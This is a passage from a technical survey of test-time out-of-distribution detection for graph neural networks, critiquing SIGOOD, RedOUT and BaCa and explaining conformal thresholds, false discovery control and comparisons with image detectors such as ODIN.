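SIGOOD changes the node vectors that the fixed network produces and leaves the graph's edges and features unchanged. Its prompt generator is a small three-layer neural network that takes a node's vector v and returns a vector PG(v) of the same length. SIGOOD adds the two to get the changed node vector, v + PG(v). *From Subtle to Significant* calls the graph with these changed vectors a prompt-enhanced graph.

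To measure the effect of the prompt, SIGOOD uses its added output layer, or scoring head, which gives each node one logit meant for ID, f₁, and one meant for OOD, f₂. It computes the node's energy from these logits before and after adding the prompt, and measures the change as

ΔE = log(energy after the prompt / energy before the prompt).

The method creates its own temporary labels, marking nodes with a positive ΔE as OOD and nodes with a negative ΔE as ID, although it aims to judge the whole graph.

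The energy preference loss compares the two groups of nodes. Let r_ood be the average energy ratio for the nodes that count as OOD, and r_id the average for the others. The loss is

L = −log σ(β log r_ood − β log r_id),

where σ is the sigmoid function and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the gap. Suppose one node's energy rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and another's falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.9, and with β = 1 the loss is 0.56. Gradient descent adjusts the prompt generator to lower this loss, which pushes the ratios further apart.

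SIGOOD then uses the changed graph as the input for the next round, so errors can build up. A node whose energy happens to rise slightly counts as OOD, and the loss then favours prompts that raise its energy further. This can happen in an ID graph too, so a growing gap between nodes isn't in itself evidence that the graph is OOD.

After the last round, the loss becomes the graph's score. *From Subtle to Significant* argues that prompts change the energy of OOD components more than that of ID components. If so, OOD graphs should have larger gaps, which give lower losses and therefore lower scores. But the paper's detection rule flags graphs with high scores. Either the formula needs a minus sign, or the method works for a different reason.

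With Esol as ID and MUV as OOD, the AUROC rose steadily as the number of iterations increased from 1,000 to 10,000, peaking at 87.72%, and further iterations did not improve it. Running 10,000 iterations is a lot of computation for a test set of only 113 ID and 113 OOD graphs.

In a test of β on BZR/COX2, AUROC was highest, at 87.36%, when β = 80. At that value, the loss in the example above would be about one ten-billionth, so gradient descent would have almost nothing to reduce. Both peaks are also the paper's main reported results for those dataset pairs. As with GOODAT's settings, finding such a peak requires OOD labels.

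The ablation tests covered three dataset pairs. Removing the preference loss caused the largest drop in AUROC, and replacing the prompt generator with a table of freely adjustable numbers also made detection worse. Generators with one or two layers did worse than the one with three. These results suggest the components matter, but they don't show that the energy measures what the paper says it measures.

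### What does the energy mean with a new scoring head?

Energy is informative in an ordinary classifier because training on ID examples tends to lower it, as Wu and colleagues proved for small training steps. SIGOOD's head hasn't had this training, and there are no ID or OOD labels at test time to train it with. Before any learning, the head's logits depend on its starting weights.

Consider two nodes with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the head sets f₁ to twice the first entry and f₂ to zero, their energies are −2.13 and −0.69. If it sets f₁ to twice the second entry instead, the energies swap. Both heads are possible starting points, but they rank the nodes in opposite orders.

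The energy formula also treats the two logits the same way. Logits of (4, 0) strongly favor ID and logits of (0, 4) strongly favor OOD, but both give an energy of −4.02. This symmetry makes sense in an ordinary two-class network, where both outputs stand for known classes and a large value for either can indicate a familiar input. When one output stands for OOD, the difference between the logits would be a more natural score.

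Negative energies cause another problem. The energy is negative whenever e^f₁ + e^f₂ is above 1, as it is for logits of (0, 0). The logarithm of a negative energy is undefined, and the logarithm of the ratio of two negative energies is defined but has the wrong sign. If a node's logits change from (4, 0) to (0.5, 0.3), its energy rises from −4.02 to −1.10. The ratio is 0.27 and its logarithm, ΔE, is −1.30, so SIGOOD would count the node as ID even though its energy has risen. If the energy changes sign, the ratio is negative and ΔE is undefined.

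SIGOOD may still detect OOD graphs well in practice. Its prompt generator uses vectors from a trained encoder, and these vectors could respond to repeated changes differently for in-distribution and OOD graphs. Any resulting signal would not be the energy of a trained classifier, so evidence for ordinary energy scores gives little support to SIGOOD.

### RedOUT's coding trees

Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redundancy-Aware Test-Time Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ID and OOD graphs share a lot of irrelevant structure, which hides the parts that distinguish them. Their method, RedOUT, tries to remove this irrelevant structure by minimising structural entropy. It then compares the fixed network's embedding with a new embedding based on the simplified view of the graph.

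Structural entropy depends on a coding tree, which groups a graph's nodes into a hierarchy. The root contains all the nodes, the leaves are single nodes, and any levels in between are groups. For a coding tree T, the entropy is

H = −Σ (g_v / vol(G)) log(vol(v) / vol(v⁺)),

where the sum covers every part v of the tree except the root. The volume vol(v) is the total number of neighbours of the nodes in v, counted separately for each node, g_v is the number of edges leaving v, and v⁺ is the part directly above v. A tree has low entropy when its groups have many edges inside them and few between them.

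For bicyclopentyl, a tree with no intermediate groups has an entropy of 3.30, using base-2 logarithms. Making each of the molecule's two five-carbon rings a group lowers this to 2.39, because only one bond joins the rings. Splitting each ring into a pair of carbons and a chain of three gives 2.23, the lowest value for a tree with one intermediate level.

RedOUT uses a faster, approximate procedure. It repeatedly merges the two parts whose merger lowers the entropy most until it has a binary tree, then removes levels until the tree has the chosen height. Building the tree requires no training. A new tree encoder then works from the leaves to the root, adding the vectors below each part and transforming the sum with a small neural network. This produces a tree embedding, Z_T, to use alongside the fixed network's embedding, Z.

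Only the tree encoder learns at test time. Its contrastive loss is low when Z_T is similar to the Z of the same graph and different from the tree embeddings of other graphs. For graph i, the loss is

−log [e^(s_i / τ) / Σ e^(s_ij / τ)],

where s_i is the similarity between the graph's two embeddings, s_ij is the similarity between its tree embedding and that of graph j, and τ is a constant. The sum covers all the other graphs in the batch.

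RedOUT adds a redundancy loss, weighted by λ, that rises when Z and Z_T are more similar than expected for graphs with the same predicted label. This loss therefore partly opposes the contrastive loss. The predicted label is the position of the largest entry after applying softmax to the embedding, not a real class. After training the tree encoder, RedOUT uses the combined loss as the OOD score.

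In the ablation on BZR/COX2, the contrastive loss alone gave an AUROC of 92.73%, the redundancy loss alone 93.04%, and both together 95.06%. The gain was larger on ClinTox/LIPO, where using both raised the AUROC from about 77% to 86.56%. The losses work better together, but these results don't establish that the trees remove only irrelevant structure. The procedure minimises entropy without information about the ID population, so it could also remove a difference that a detector needs.

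The trees can also fail to distinguish graphs that message passing cannot distinguish. With one intermediate level, the lowest-entropy trees for decalin and bicyclopentyl have the same shape. Both group the carbons into two pairs and two chains of three, with an entropy of 2.23. If all the carbons have the same features, the tree encoder receives identical inputs and gives both molecules the same embedding. Hou and colleagues tested tree heights from two to five, and the best height varied between datasets.

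### BaCa's dictionaries

BaCa, from largely the same research group, learns by collecting examples to compare incoming graphs with. The contrastive loss used to train the encoder gives each test graph an initial OOD score. BaCa then divides the current batch into provisional ID and OOD groups.

For graphs in each group, BaCa estimates graphons. A graphon is a function W(x, y) that gives the probability of an edge between nodes at positions x and y, and BaCa stores it as a table of probabilities. It mixes two graphons from the same group using

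W_s = λW_i + (1 − λ)W_j.

If two graphons have edge probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 at the same position, mixing them equally gives 0.6. BaCa samples synthetic graphs of random sizes from the mixture to add variety near the boundary between the groups.

Hou and colleagues prove that the mixture roughly preserves the frequency of small patterns, such as triangles, if the two graphons are similar. This result doesn't help if the initial score has put a graph in the wrong group. Graphons also describe only edges, not node features. Without their hydrogens, nitromethane and isobutane have the same star shape, so edges alone cannot distinguish them.

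BaCa stores embeddings from each group in an ID dictionary and an OOD dictionary of limited size. The dictionaries are meant to keep borderline examples, but the paper's update rule seems to work against this. A new OOD example is added only if its score is higher than the lowest score in the OOD dictionary. If that dictionary holds examples with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, a new one with 0.9 would replace the 0.6, moving the collection away from the boundary.

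To score a graph, BaCa finds the dictionary entries most similar to its embedding, using five entries in the main experiments. An attention mechanism, which is a learned way of weighting these entries, produces an ID term and an OOD term. The final score is

S = S_pre + β(S_in + S_out),

where S_pre is the initial score. S_in is negative when the graph resembles the ID dictionary, and S_out is positive when it resembles the OOD dictionary. BaCa learns three attention matrices by treating the dictionary entries as labelled examples. Those labels also come from the initial score, so a consistent error in that score can become part of what BaCa learns.

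An earlier method, D2GO, also used two dictionaries, but the user had to choose how much weight to give each. BaCa's attention mechanism is meant to set this balance automatically. The user still has to choose β, and Hou and colleagues selected BaCa's key settings with a grid search, which tries many combinations.

The ablation shows what each dictionary contributes:

| Dictionaries used | BZR/COX2 AUROC (%) | PTC-MR/MUTAG AUROC (%) |
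|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92.95 | 77.59 |
| OOD only | 93.22 | 85.71 |
| ID only | 93.66 | 84.65 |
| Both | 94.23 | 86.53 |

On BZR/COX2, the dictionaries raise the AUROC by only 1.28 percentage points over the initial score. The initial score alone already beats GOODAT by almost 11 points on this pair, so most of BaCa's advantage there comes from the encoder and the initial score rather than test-time learning. RedOUT starts from a similarly trained encoder and also scores about 93% with either of its losses removed. The dictionaries contribute more on PTC-MR/MUTAG, where they raise the AUROC by nearly nine points.

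### How a frozen network can give a changing score

When a detector learns at test time, its score D(f, G) can also depend on its learned parameters, θ, and on the other graphs or stored examples it uses, R. A fuller notation for the score is D(f, G; θ, R).

RedOUT's contrastive loss for a graph depends on the other graphs in its batch. Suppose a graph's two embeddings have a similarity of 0.8, τ is 1, and the batch contains two other graphs. If their tree embeddings have similarities of 0.2 and 0.1 to this graph's tree embedding, the loss is 0.04. Replacing them with graphs that have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 raises the loss to 0.74, although neither the graph nor any learned parameter has changed. A graph unlike the rest of its batch has a smaller sum in the denominator, so this part of the score makes it look more ID.

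BaCa's score for a graph can also change over time. For example, suppose a graph has an initial score of 0.50, β is 0.5, and the threshold is 0.60. If the dictionary terms add up to −0.20, the final score is 0.40 and BaCa accepts the graph. Later, after BaCa has added similar examples to the OOD dictionary, the terms might add up to 0.40, which would raise the same graph's score to 0.70 and cause BaCa to flag it. The change could correct a miss, or create a false alarm if the new examples were ID graphs that BaCa had put in the wrong dictionary.

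It is less clear whether a graph's score depends on the other test graphs in GOODAT and SIGOOD. GOODAT has separate masks for each graph, but the graphs can affect one another's scores if they share the estimator q or the reference distribution φ. In SIGOOD, sharing one prompt generator across the whole test set would make each score depend on the other graphs. Training a new generator for each graph would avoid this but could require thousands of iterations per graph.

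In every method below, the original network's weights stay frozen.

| Method | What it learns | Data used for learning | Does a graph's score depend on other test graphs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAGOD | A small network that sets edge strengths | ID training graphs | No |
| *Disentangled Graph Prompting* | Two generators of edge weights | Labelled ID training graphs | No |
| GOODAT | Feature and edge masks for each graph | Unlabelled test graphs | Only through shared parts such as q or φ |
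| SIGOOD | A prompt generator, used with an added scoring head | Unlabelled test graphs | Yes, if the graphs share a generator |
| RedOUT | A tree encoder | Unlabelled test graphs | Yes, through the shared encoder and the batch |
| BaCa | Three attention matrices and the contents of two dictionaries | Unlabelled test graphs and synthetic graphs made from them | Yes, including graphs from earlier batches |

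A user who needs a graph to get the same score every time can stop the learning and save θ and R. For BaCa, this means saving the attention matrices, the dictionaries and a fixed set of comparison graphs, because its initial score is a contrastive loss. RedOUT would need a saved tree encoder and a similar comparison set. The detector would then no longer adapt to new kinds of graphs.

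## How is the threshold chosen, and what does it guarantee?

Once learning stops, the score is a fixed function again, but the detector still needs a threshold. The developer usually scores a calibration set of ID graphs held out from training and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. With 200 calibration graphs, this is the 190th score in ascending order, and the detector flags any graph with a higher score. Ten of the calibration graphs (5%) score higher, so about 5% of new ID graphs should too.

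Training graphs are a poor substitute for held-out ones because training tends to lower their energy. Suppose the scores of training graphs and new ID graphs follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, but new ID graphs score half a standard deviation higher on average. A threshold that flags 5% of the training graphs would then flag 13% of new ID graphs. With nearest-neighbour scores, if the calibration graphs are also among the stored references, each one is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. With k = 1, the threshold would be zero and the detector would flag every graph whose embedding isn't an exact copy of a stored one.

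### The miss rate stays unknown

The calibration set contains no OOD graphs, so it can't be used to estimate the miss rate. In the ring-count example, flagging molecules with three or more rings gives a false alarm rate of 5%. The same rule misses 50% of the OOD molecules if they come from the ring-rich population and 99% if they come from the chain-rich one.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a low miss rate either. If ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the AUROC determines how many OOD graphs the detector catches at a 5% false-alarm rate:

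| AUROC | OOD graphs caught |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 18% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 75% |

A threshold that accepts most ID nodes may still catch few OOD nodes. In node-level tests, Cai and colleagues chose thresholds that accepted at least 95% of ID nodes. For the feature, structural and compound shifts, all eight detectors also accepted about 94% to 96% of OOD nodes, so an alarm was almost no evidence that a node was OOD. GPN, which estimates a density for each known class, did somewhat better on unseen classes. On graphs whose edges did not depend on class, it had an AUROC of 61.1% and caught 8.4% of OOD nodes.

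These thresholds came from the scores of the ID test nodes, so the false-alarm rate on those nodes could not exceed 5%. In real use, the threshold has to come from other data, so the false-alarm rate can differ from the intended one.

### Two meanings of FPR95

Many papers report FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95%", but they define it differently depending on whether ID or OOD inputs count as "positive". Cai and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so they define FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when the threshold is at the 95th percentile of ID scores. Other studies treat OOD inputs as positive, so they set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs that the detector flags.

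Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID graphs and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for OOD graphs. A threshold at the 95th percentile of ID scores, 1.64, misses 25% of OOD graphs. Catching 95% of OOD graphs requires a threshold of −0.29, which wrongly flags 61% of ID graphs. The same detector's FPR95 is therefore 25% or 61%, depending on the definition.

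Only the definition used by Cai and colleagues corresponds to a threshold that a developer can set without OOD examples. The difference between the two definitions is easy to overlook because lower is better under both, and an uninformative score gets 95% under both. The two numbers are also equal when the normal distributions have the same standard deviation.

### The conformal rule

The percentile rule only approximates the target false-alarm rate, and the error can be large for small calibration sets. With 20 calibration graphs, the 95th percentile is the 19th score in ascending order. A new ID graph is equally likely to take any of the 21 positions in the combined ranking, and the detector flags it if it lands in the top two. The false-alarm rate is therefore 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the 5% target.

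Conformal prediction corrects this by counting the new graph as part of the ranking. For a test graph with score s and n calibration graphs, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

The detector flags the graph if p ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.

Suppose the test graph is ID and there are no ties. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. If it is the k-th highest, then k − 1 calibration scores are higher and p = k / (n + 1). The detector flags the graph when k is at most α(n + 1), so the probability of a false alarm is ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1), which is at most α. Ties only make p larger, so they cannot raise the false-alarm rate above α.

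With n = 199 and α = 0.05, the detector flags a graph if at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as the graph's own score, because (1 + 9) / 200 = 0.05. An ID graph causes a false alarm only if its score is among the top ten of all 200, which has a probability of exactly 5%. The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest calibration score, and the detector flags any graph that scores above it.

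With n calibration graphs, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1). For 18 calibration graphs, this is 1/19, or 0.053, so the detector cannot flag any graph at α = 0.05, however unusual. With 19, it can flag a graph that scores higher than all of them. Using α = 0.01 requires at least 99 calibration graphs.

### What the guarantee assumes

The argument requires the calibration graphs and a new ID graph to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent random draws from one population satisfy this condition. It may fail when a laboratory calibrates on last year's compounds and then starts a new project. For example, if molecules with three or more rings rise from 5% to 15% of the ID population, the false-alarm rate of the three-ring rule also rises from 5% to 15%.

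Exchangeability is easier to justify for separate molecules than for nodes in a single graph, because the scores of linked nodes can depend on one another. Cai and colleagues note that conformal methods for nodes have guarantees when the split is random and the method satisfies suitable symmetry conditions.

The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it holds on average over possible calibration sets and over all ID graphs. A particular calibration set can give a higher or lower false-alarm rate. With 199 calibration graphs and α = 0.05, about nine in ten calibration sets would produce a long-run rate between 3% and 8%. With 1,999 graphs, the range narrows to 4.2%–5.8%.

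An average false-alarm rate over ID graphs can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of ID molecules belong to a common chemical family with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 10% belong to a rare family with a rate of 32%. The overall rate is the guaranteed 5% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%), but a chemist who works only on the rare family will see about a third of valid molecules flagged. A separate calibration set for each family would fix this if each set had enough molecules and the detector could identify a new molecule's family.

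### CGOD

*Conformal graph-level out-of-distribution detection with adaptive data augmentation* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to whole graphs. Its method, CGOD, starts from a pretrained detector and learns augmentations, which are changes to a graph's representation. CGOD scores each changed version and combines the scores to reduce the influence of any single misleading one. It learns the augmentations using measures of how consistent the scores are and how diverse the changed representations are.

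Cai and colleagues explain that CGOD learns the augmentations on one set of ID graphs and computes the calibration scores on another. If it used the same graphs for both, the augmentations could fit those graphs in particular, and the calibration scores would no longer be comparable with the scores of new ID graphs.

Lin and colleagues report that CGOD outperformed several competitive baselines on multiple real-world datasets. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score learned separately from the calibration and test graphs, so the better detection must come from the score. Giving each graph a random score would also satisfy the guarantee, but would catch only about 5% of OOD graphs at a 5% false-alarm limit.

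When ID graphs are scarce, splitting the data leaves few for calibration. A laboratory that has 100 spare ID graphs and uses half to learn the augmentations has 50 left. At α = 0.05, the detector can then flag a graph only if at most one calibration score is at least as high as the graph's own. The false-alarm rate is 2/51, or 3.9%, which is below the allowed 5%, so the detector misses some OOD graphs that it could have caught.

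### Limiting misses as well

A method can also limit the miss rate if it has labelled examples of what it should detect. *CRC-SGAD* (2025) does this for supervised graph anomaly detection. It controls both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate by giving each case a prediction set, which can contain more than one label when the evidence is unclear. The paper reports statistically significant improvements in controlling both rates in experiments with four datasets and five anomaly detectors.

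Controlling both error rates can leave many molecules undecided. In the ring-count example, the detector could accept molecules with no rings, flag those with three or more, and leave the rest undecided. If the OOD molecules come from the ring-rich population, it wrongly flags 5% of ID molecules and wrongly accepts 5% of OOD ones, but leaves 45% of each group undecided.

The limit on misses applies only to anomalies like the labelled ones. If the OOD molecules come from the chain-rich population instead, the same rule accepts 80% of them. A detector meant to catch unknown kinds of graph therefore can't rely on this guarantee, but the guarantee can be useful when a laboratory knows which unfamiliar chemistry to expect.

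### How many alarms are correct?

A 5% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are correct. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common OOD graphs are. Suppose a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate, catches 60% of OOD graphs and receives 10,000 graphs:

| OOD share | OOD graphs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 92% |
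| 10% | 600 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 57% |
| 1% | 60 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 11% |

In the last row, a chemist who follows up every alarm will find that eight out of nine are false. Raising the threshold would lower that proportion, but it would also catch fewer OOD graphs. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, a threshold high enough for half of the alarms to be correct would catch only about 14 of the 100 OOD graphs.

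A user can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of m test graphs from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q / m, where q is the chosen limit. It then flags the k graphs with the lowest p-values. If the graphs are independent of one another and the score is fixed, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q.

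This procedure can require many more calibration graphs. Flagging 60 of 10,000 graphs with a limit of 20% requires the 60th-smallest p-value to be at most 60 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.0012, and a p-value that low requires at least 833 calibration graphs. With 199, the lowest possible p-value is 0.005, so the procedure would flag either at least 250 graphs or none.

*Conformal novelty detection for multiple metabolic networks* tests this kind of control on whole graphs. It reports false discovery rates for 24 combinations of two procedures, three types of graph network and four collections of graphs, each averaged over 100 subsampled datasets. With a limit of 20%, the averages ranged from 0% to 19%. These results support the guarantee, but the lowest values do not necessarily indicate good detection, because a detector that raises no alarms has a false discovery rate of zero.

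### Setting a threshold without ID data

Percentile and conformal thresholds require ID graphs, which the strict test-time setting doesn't provide. *From Subtle to Significant* calls SIGOOD's threshold "predefined" but gives no rule for choosing it. Wang and colleagues' task definition describes η only as a threshold. Both papers measure detection by AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, but a user who has to accept or reject a particular molecule does need one.

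The developer could set the threshold before releasing the model and include the threshold with the weights. This fits the word "predefined" and doesn't require sharing any training graphs. The developer could also supply all the calibration scores, so that users could compute p-values and choose their own α. This works well for a fixed score such as energy, as long as the user's ID graphs come from the same population as the developer's.

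A supplied threshold is much less reliable for methods that learn at test time. SIGOOD's scores depend on the starting weights of its scoring head, and RedOUT's depend on the rest of the batch. The developer could run the full procedure on held-out ID graphs before release, but those batches would contain no OOD graphs, while the user's batches might contain many. The learned parameters could then differ, so the same ID graph could get different scores.

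Another option is to use part of the unlabelled test batch as a calibration set. The trouble is that this part can contain OOD graphs too. Take a detector that would catch 60% of OOD graphs at a 5% false-alarm rate, with normally distributed scores of equal spread, and set its threshold at the 95th percentile of a large test batch:

| OOD share of the batch | False-alarm rate | OOD graphs caught |
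|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 38% |
| 50% | Below 0.1% | 10% |

High-scoring OOD graphs raise the threshold, so the detector catches a smaller share of them when they are more common. If the score tends to rank OOD graphs below ID graphs, the false-alarm rate can rise. For example, if half the batch were OOD and every OOD graph scored below every ID graph, flagging the top 5% of the batch would flag 10% of the ID graphs.

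A laboratory could have a chemist check a random sample of the batch and keep the confirmed ID graphs for calibration. This method is sound, but it means the detector has ID data after all. The sample must be random because choosing the graphs with the lowest scores, which are probably ID, would make the threshold too low.

The user can also assume what share of the batch is OOD and flag that share, starting with the highest scores. Open-WRF, a node-level method in the survey by Cai and colleagues, ranks nodes by an existing OOD score, labels them according to an assumed OOD share, and trains a small graph network on those labels to decide which nodes to reject.

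A wrong assumption about the share of OOD graphs causes errors even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose the user assumes that 10% of 10,000 graphs are OOD and flags 1,000. If the true share is 1%, at least 900 of the alarms are false. If it is 50%, the detector misses at least 4,000 of the 5,000 OOD graphs. Half of the graphs in the GOODAT and SIGOOD tests were OOD, so flagging the top half of the ranking would have been reasonable there, but users outside a benchmark aren't told the share.

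Placing the threshold in a gap between scores can fail, because a gap can have causes other than OOD graphs. For example, in a toxicity model with logits (z, 0), molecules confidently classified as toxic have energies near −4, and those confidently classified as non-toxic have energies near 0. A batch containing only such ID molecules would have a clear gap, and a threshold there would flag all the non-toxic ones as OOD.

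### When the score keeps changing

Conformal prediction compares a new graph's score with calibration scores, so all of them must come from the same scoring rule. A detector that keeps learning can break this condition even if its network stays fixed. Suppose a developer calibrates BaCa once, and dictionary updates then raise every in-distribution score by one standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%.

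Cai and colleagues say that a guarantee for an adaptive detector must account for these updates and for how the calibration scores are constructed. They leave error control under explicit update rules to future work. Some adaptive detectors could still keep the conformal guarantee if ID graphs are available for calibration.

The simplest case is a method that learns separately for each graph. If GOODAT fits new masks to each graph and shares nothing between graphs, the fitting process is a fixed score function that is slow to compute. The developer can run the same process on each calibration graph and apply the conformal rule as usual.

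If a method learns from a whole batch, one can add the calibration graphs to the batch and hide from the method which ones they are. Swapping a calibration graph with an ID test graph would then only swap their scores, so the test graph's score is still equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. The guarantee therefore holds even though the method has learned from the test graphs and some of them may be OOD. A version of SIGOOD with one shared prompt generator could work this way, but it would have to repeat the learning and calibration for every new batch.

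A detector that updates its dictionaries as graphs arrive has to recompute the calibration scores with the new dictionaries after each update. It also has to score each incoming graph before adding it to a dictionary. Otherwise, an ID graph wrongly placed in the OOD dictionary would match itself perfectly, while the calibration graphs would have no such match. If the detector uses its own alarms to decide which dictionary a graph goes into, the scoring rule is no longer independent of the calibration set, because the alarms depend on the calibration scores. The effect may be small, but the proof no longer applies.

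The threshold can also adapt to gradual changes in the ID population. Gibbs and Candès introduced one such method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. A simple version for OOD detection raises the threshold by γ(1 − α) after each false alarm and lowers it by γα after each correctly accepted ID graph, where γ is a small step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0095 and a correct acceptance lowers it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one ID graph in 20 causes a false alarm.

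If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range, because it can only fall when it is above 1 and only rise when it is below 0. After T ID graphs, the observed false-alarm rate must therefore be within (1 + γ) / (γT) of α, regardless of how the scores or the ID population have changed. With γ = 0.01, this margin is about one percentage point after 10,000 ID graphs.

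But someone has to find out which graphs were ID, including those the detector accepted. If a correct alarm is counted as false, the detector will raise the threshold and miss more OOD graphs. The limit applies only to the average over the whole period, so a long run without false alarms can offset a week in which the detector flags most ID graphs.

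## How does detection on graphs differ from detection on images and tables?

The score formulas, the comparison with a threshold and the conformal rule are the same for images, tables and graphs. If a photograph, a patient record and a molecule all produce logits of (2, 1), each has a confidence of 0.73 and an energy of −2.31.

The three settings differ in what goes into the model and what the model has learned, and this affects how well each score works.

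| | Images | Tables | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A fixed grid of pixel values | Fixed columns, often of mixed types | Any number of nodes, in no particular order |
| What can shift | Objects, style, image quality | Column values, and how columns relate to each other | Node features, edges and size, separately or together |
| What a fixed model offers | Logits and embeddings, often from a very large pretrained encoder | Class probabilities, and often no embedding | Logits, node vectors and a pooled embedding, usually from a small training set |
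| Simple baselines | Confidence; distances between embeddings | Distances or densities on the raw columns | Atom counts; fingerprint similarity |
| Typical OOD test data | Photographs of other classes | A held-out class or a new group of patients | Another dataset, or a held-out chemical or protein family |

### Nudging pixels and nudging bonds

A pixel value can change slightly without changing what a picture shows. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used this fact in a detector called ODIN. Before scoring an image x, ODIN changes it to

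x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ log p_max(x)).

The gradient ∇ shows whether increasing each pixel value would raise the confidence. ODIN changes every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence, runs the fixed network again on the resulting image x̃, and uses the new confidence as the score. It also divides the logits by a temperature, which was 1,000 in one of the main experiments. At that temperature the class probabilities are nearly equal, and confidence ranks images by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit.

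The nudge makes the network more confident about every image, so it helps only if confidence rises more for ID images than for OOD ones. For a small step ε, log p_max rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose an ID image and an OOD image both start with a confidence of 0.70, and the sum is 200 for the ID image and 50 for the OOD image. With ε = 0.001, log p_max rises by 0.20 and 0.05, which raises the confidences to about 0.85 and 0.74, so the ID image now ranks above the OOD one.

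Liang and colleagues reported large gains. In one test, the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the OOD images were crops from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With 95% of ID images accepted, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. But they chose the temperature and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for ε so that it doesn't need OOD images.

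ODIN did less well in the image benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5*. On CIFAR-10's harder OOD sets its AUROC was 82.9%, compared with 88.0% for plain confidence, but on the easier ImageNet sets it beat plain confidence by 89.5% to 85.2%. The benchmark tunes detectors on OOD classes that don't appear in the test. It also leaves out the kind of resized images that Liang and colleagues used, because artefacts in them make detection trivial.

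Edges have no direct equivalent of this nudge, because a bond is either present or absent. Software can treat an entry of the adjacency matrix as an ordinary number and compute its gradient, but lowering the entry from 1 by 0.001 leaves 0.999 of a bond. In the toy network, making this change to nitromethane's carbon–nitrogen bond raises the toxic logit by 0.0005. The result isn't a slightly different molecule in the way that x̃ is a slightly different photograph.

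The smallest real change is adding or deleting a whole bond, which can greatly affect the network's confidence. Deleting the carbon–nitrogen bond raises the toy network's confidence from 0.73 to 0.82, and adding a bond between the two oxygens raises it to 0.88. Both changes produce a different structure, which may have a different correct label. Finding the best single change is also slow, because a graph with 20 nodes has 190 pairs of nodes, and trying every addition or deletion takes 190 runs of the network. ODIN needs one gradient calculation and one further run.

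ODIN changes each input by a small step, which doesn't work directly on bonds or atom types because they are discrete. An atom can't be 99.9% carbon and 0.1% nitrogen, for example. Continuous node features, such as an atom's position in space, could take ODIN's step directly. Test-time learning avoids the problem by using masks, which allow fractional edges, or prompts, which change node vectors.

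### Near and far images

*OpenOOD v1.5* sorts its OOD images into near and far sets. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show particular kinds of object. CIFAR-100 comes from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10, so a detector can't separate the two by photographic style. The benchmark's developers removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. The far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

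ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this kind of sorting, so the developers looked at how well existing detectors did on each set and labeled the harder sets "near". The finding that near sets are harder is therefore partly a result of how the sets were labeled on ImageNet, though not on CIFAR.

No score is best on every dataset. ASH, which trims the embedding before the output layer, had the highest AUROCs among post-hoc methods on ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50 classifier, at 78.2% for the near sets and 95.7% for the far ones. On CIFAR-10's near sets, it reached only 75.3%, while the nearest-neighbour score reached 90.6%. Covariate shift also makes detection less accurate. Adding corrupted and restyled photographs of known classes to the ID side lowered the AUROC of plain confidence on ImageNet's near sets from 76.0% to 60.8%.

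Newer scores have brought modest gains. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measure how sharply the energy curves around an image's embedding, and report that this improves AUROC by an average of 1.63% over earlier methods. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare photographs with text, including names for things outside the known classes. Its AUROC was 96.7% on textures but 84.2% on NINCO, one of the near ImageNet sets.

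Larger encoders have made more difference. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 post-hoc scores on EVA02-L, an image classifier with 305 million weights. The best score for each set had an AUROC of 96.7% on NINCO and 92.7% on SSB-hard, the other near-OOD set for ImageNet. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because picking the best of 21 scores requires OOD labels. EVA02-L had also trained on labels from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which SSB-hard takes its classes, so some of these classes may have been new only to the final output layer.

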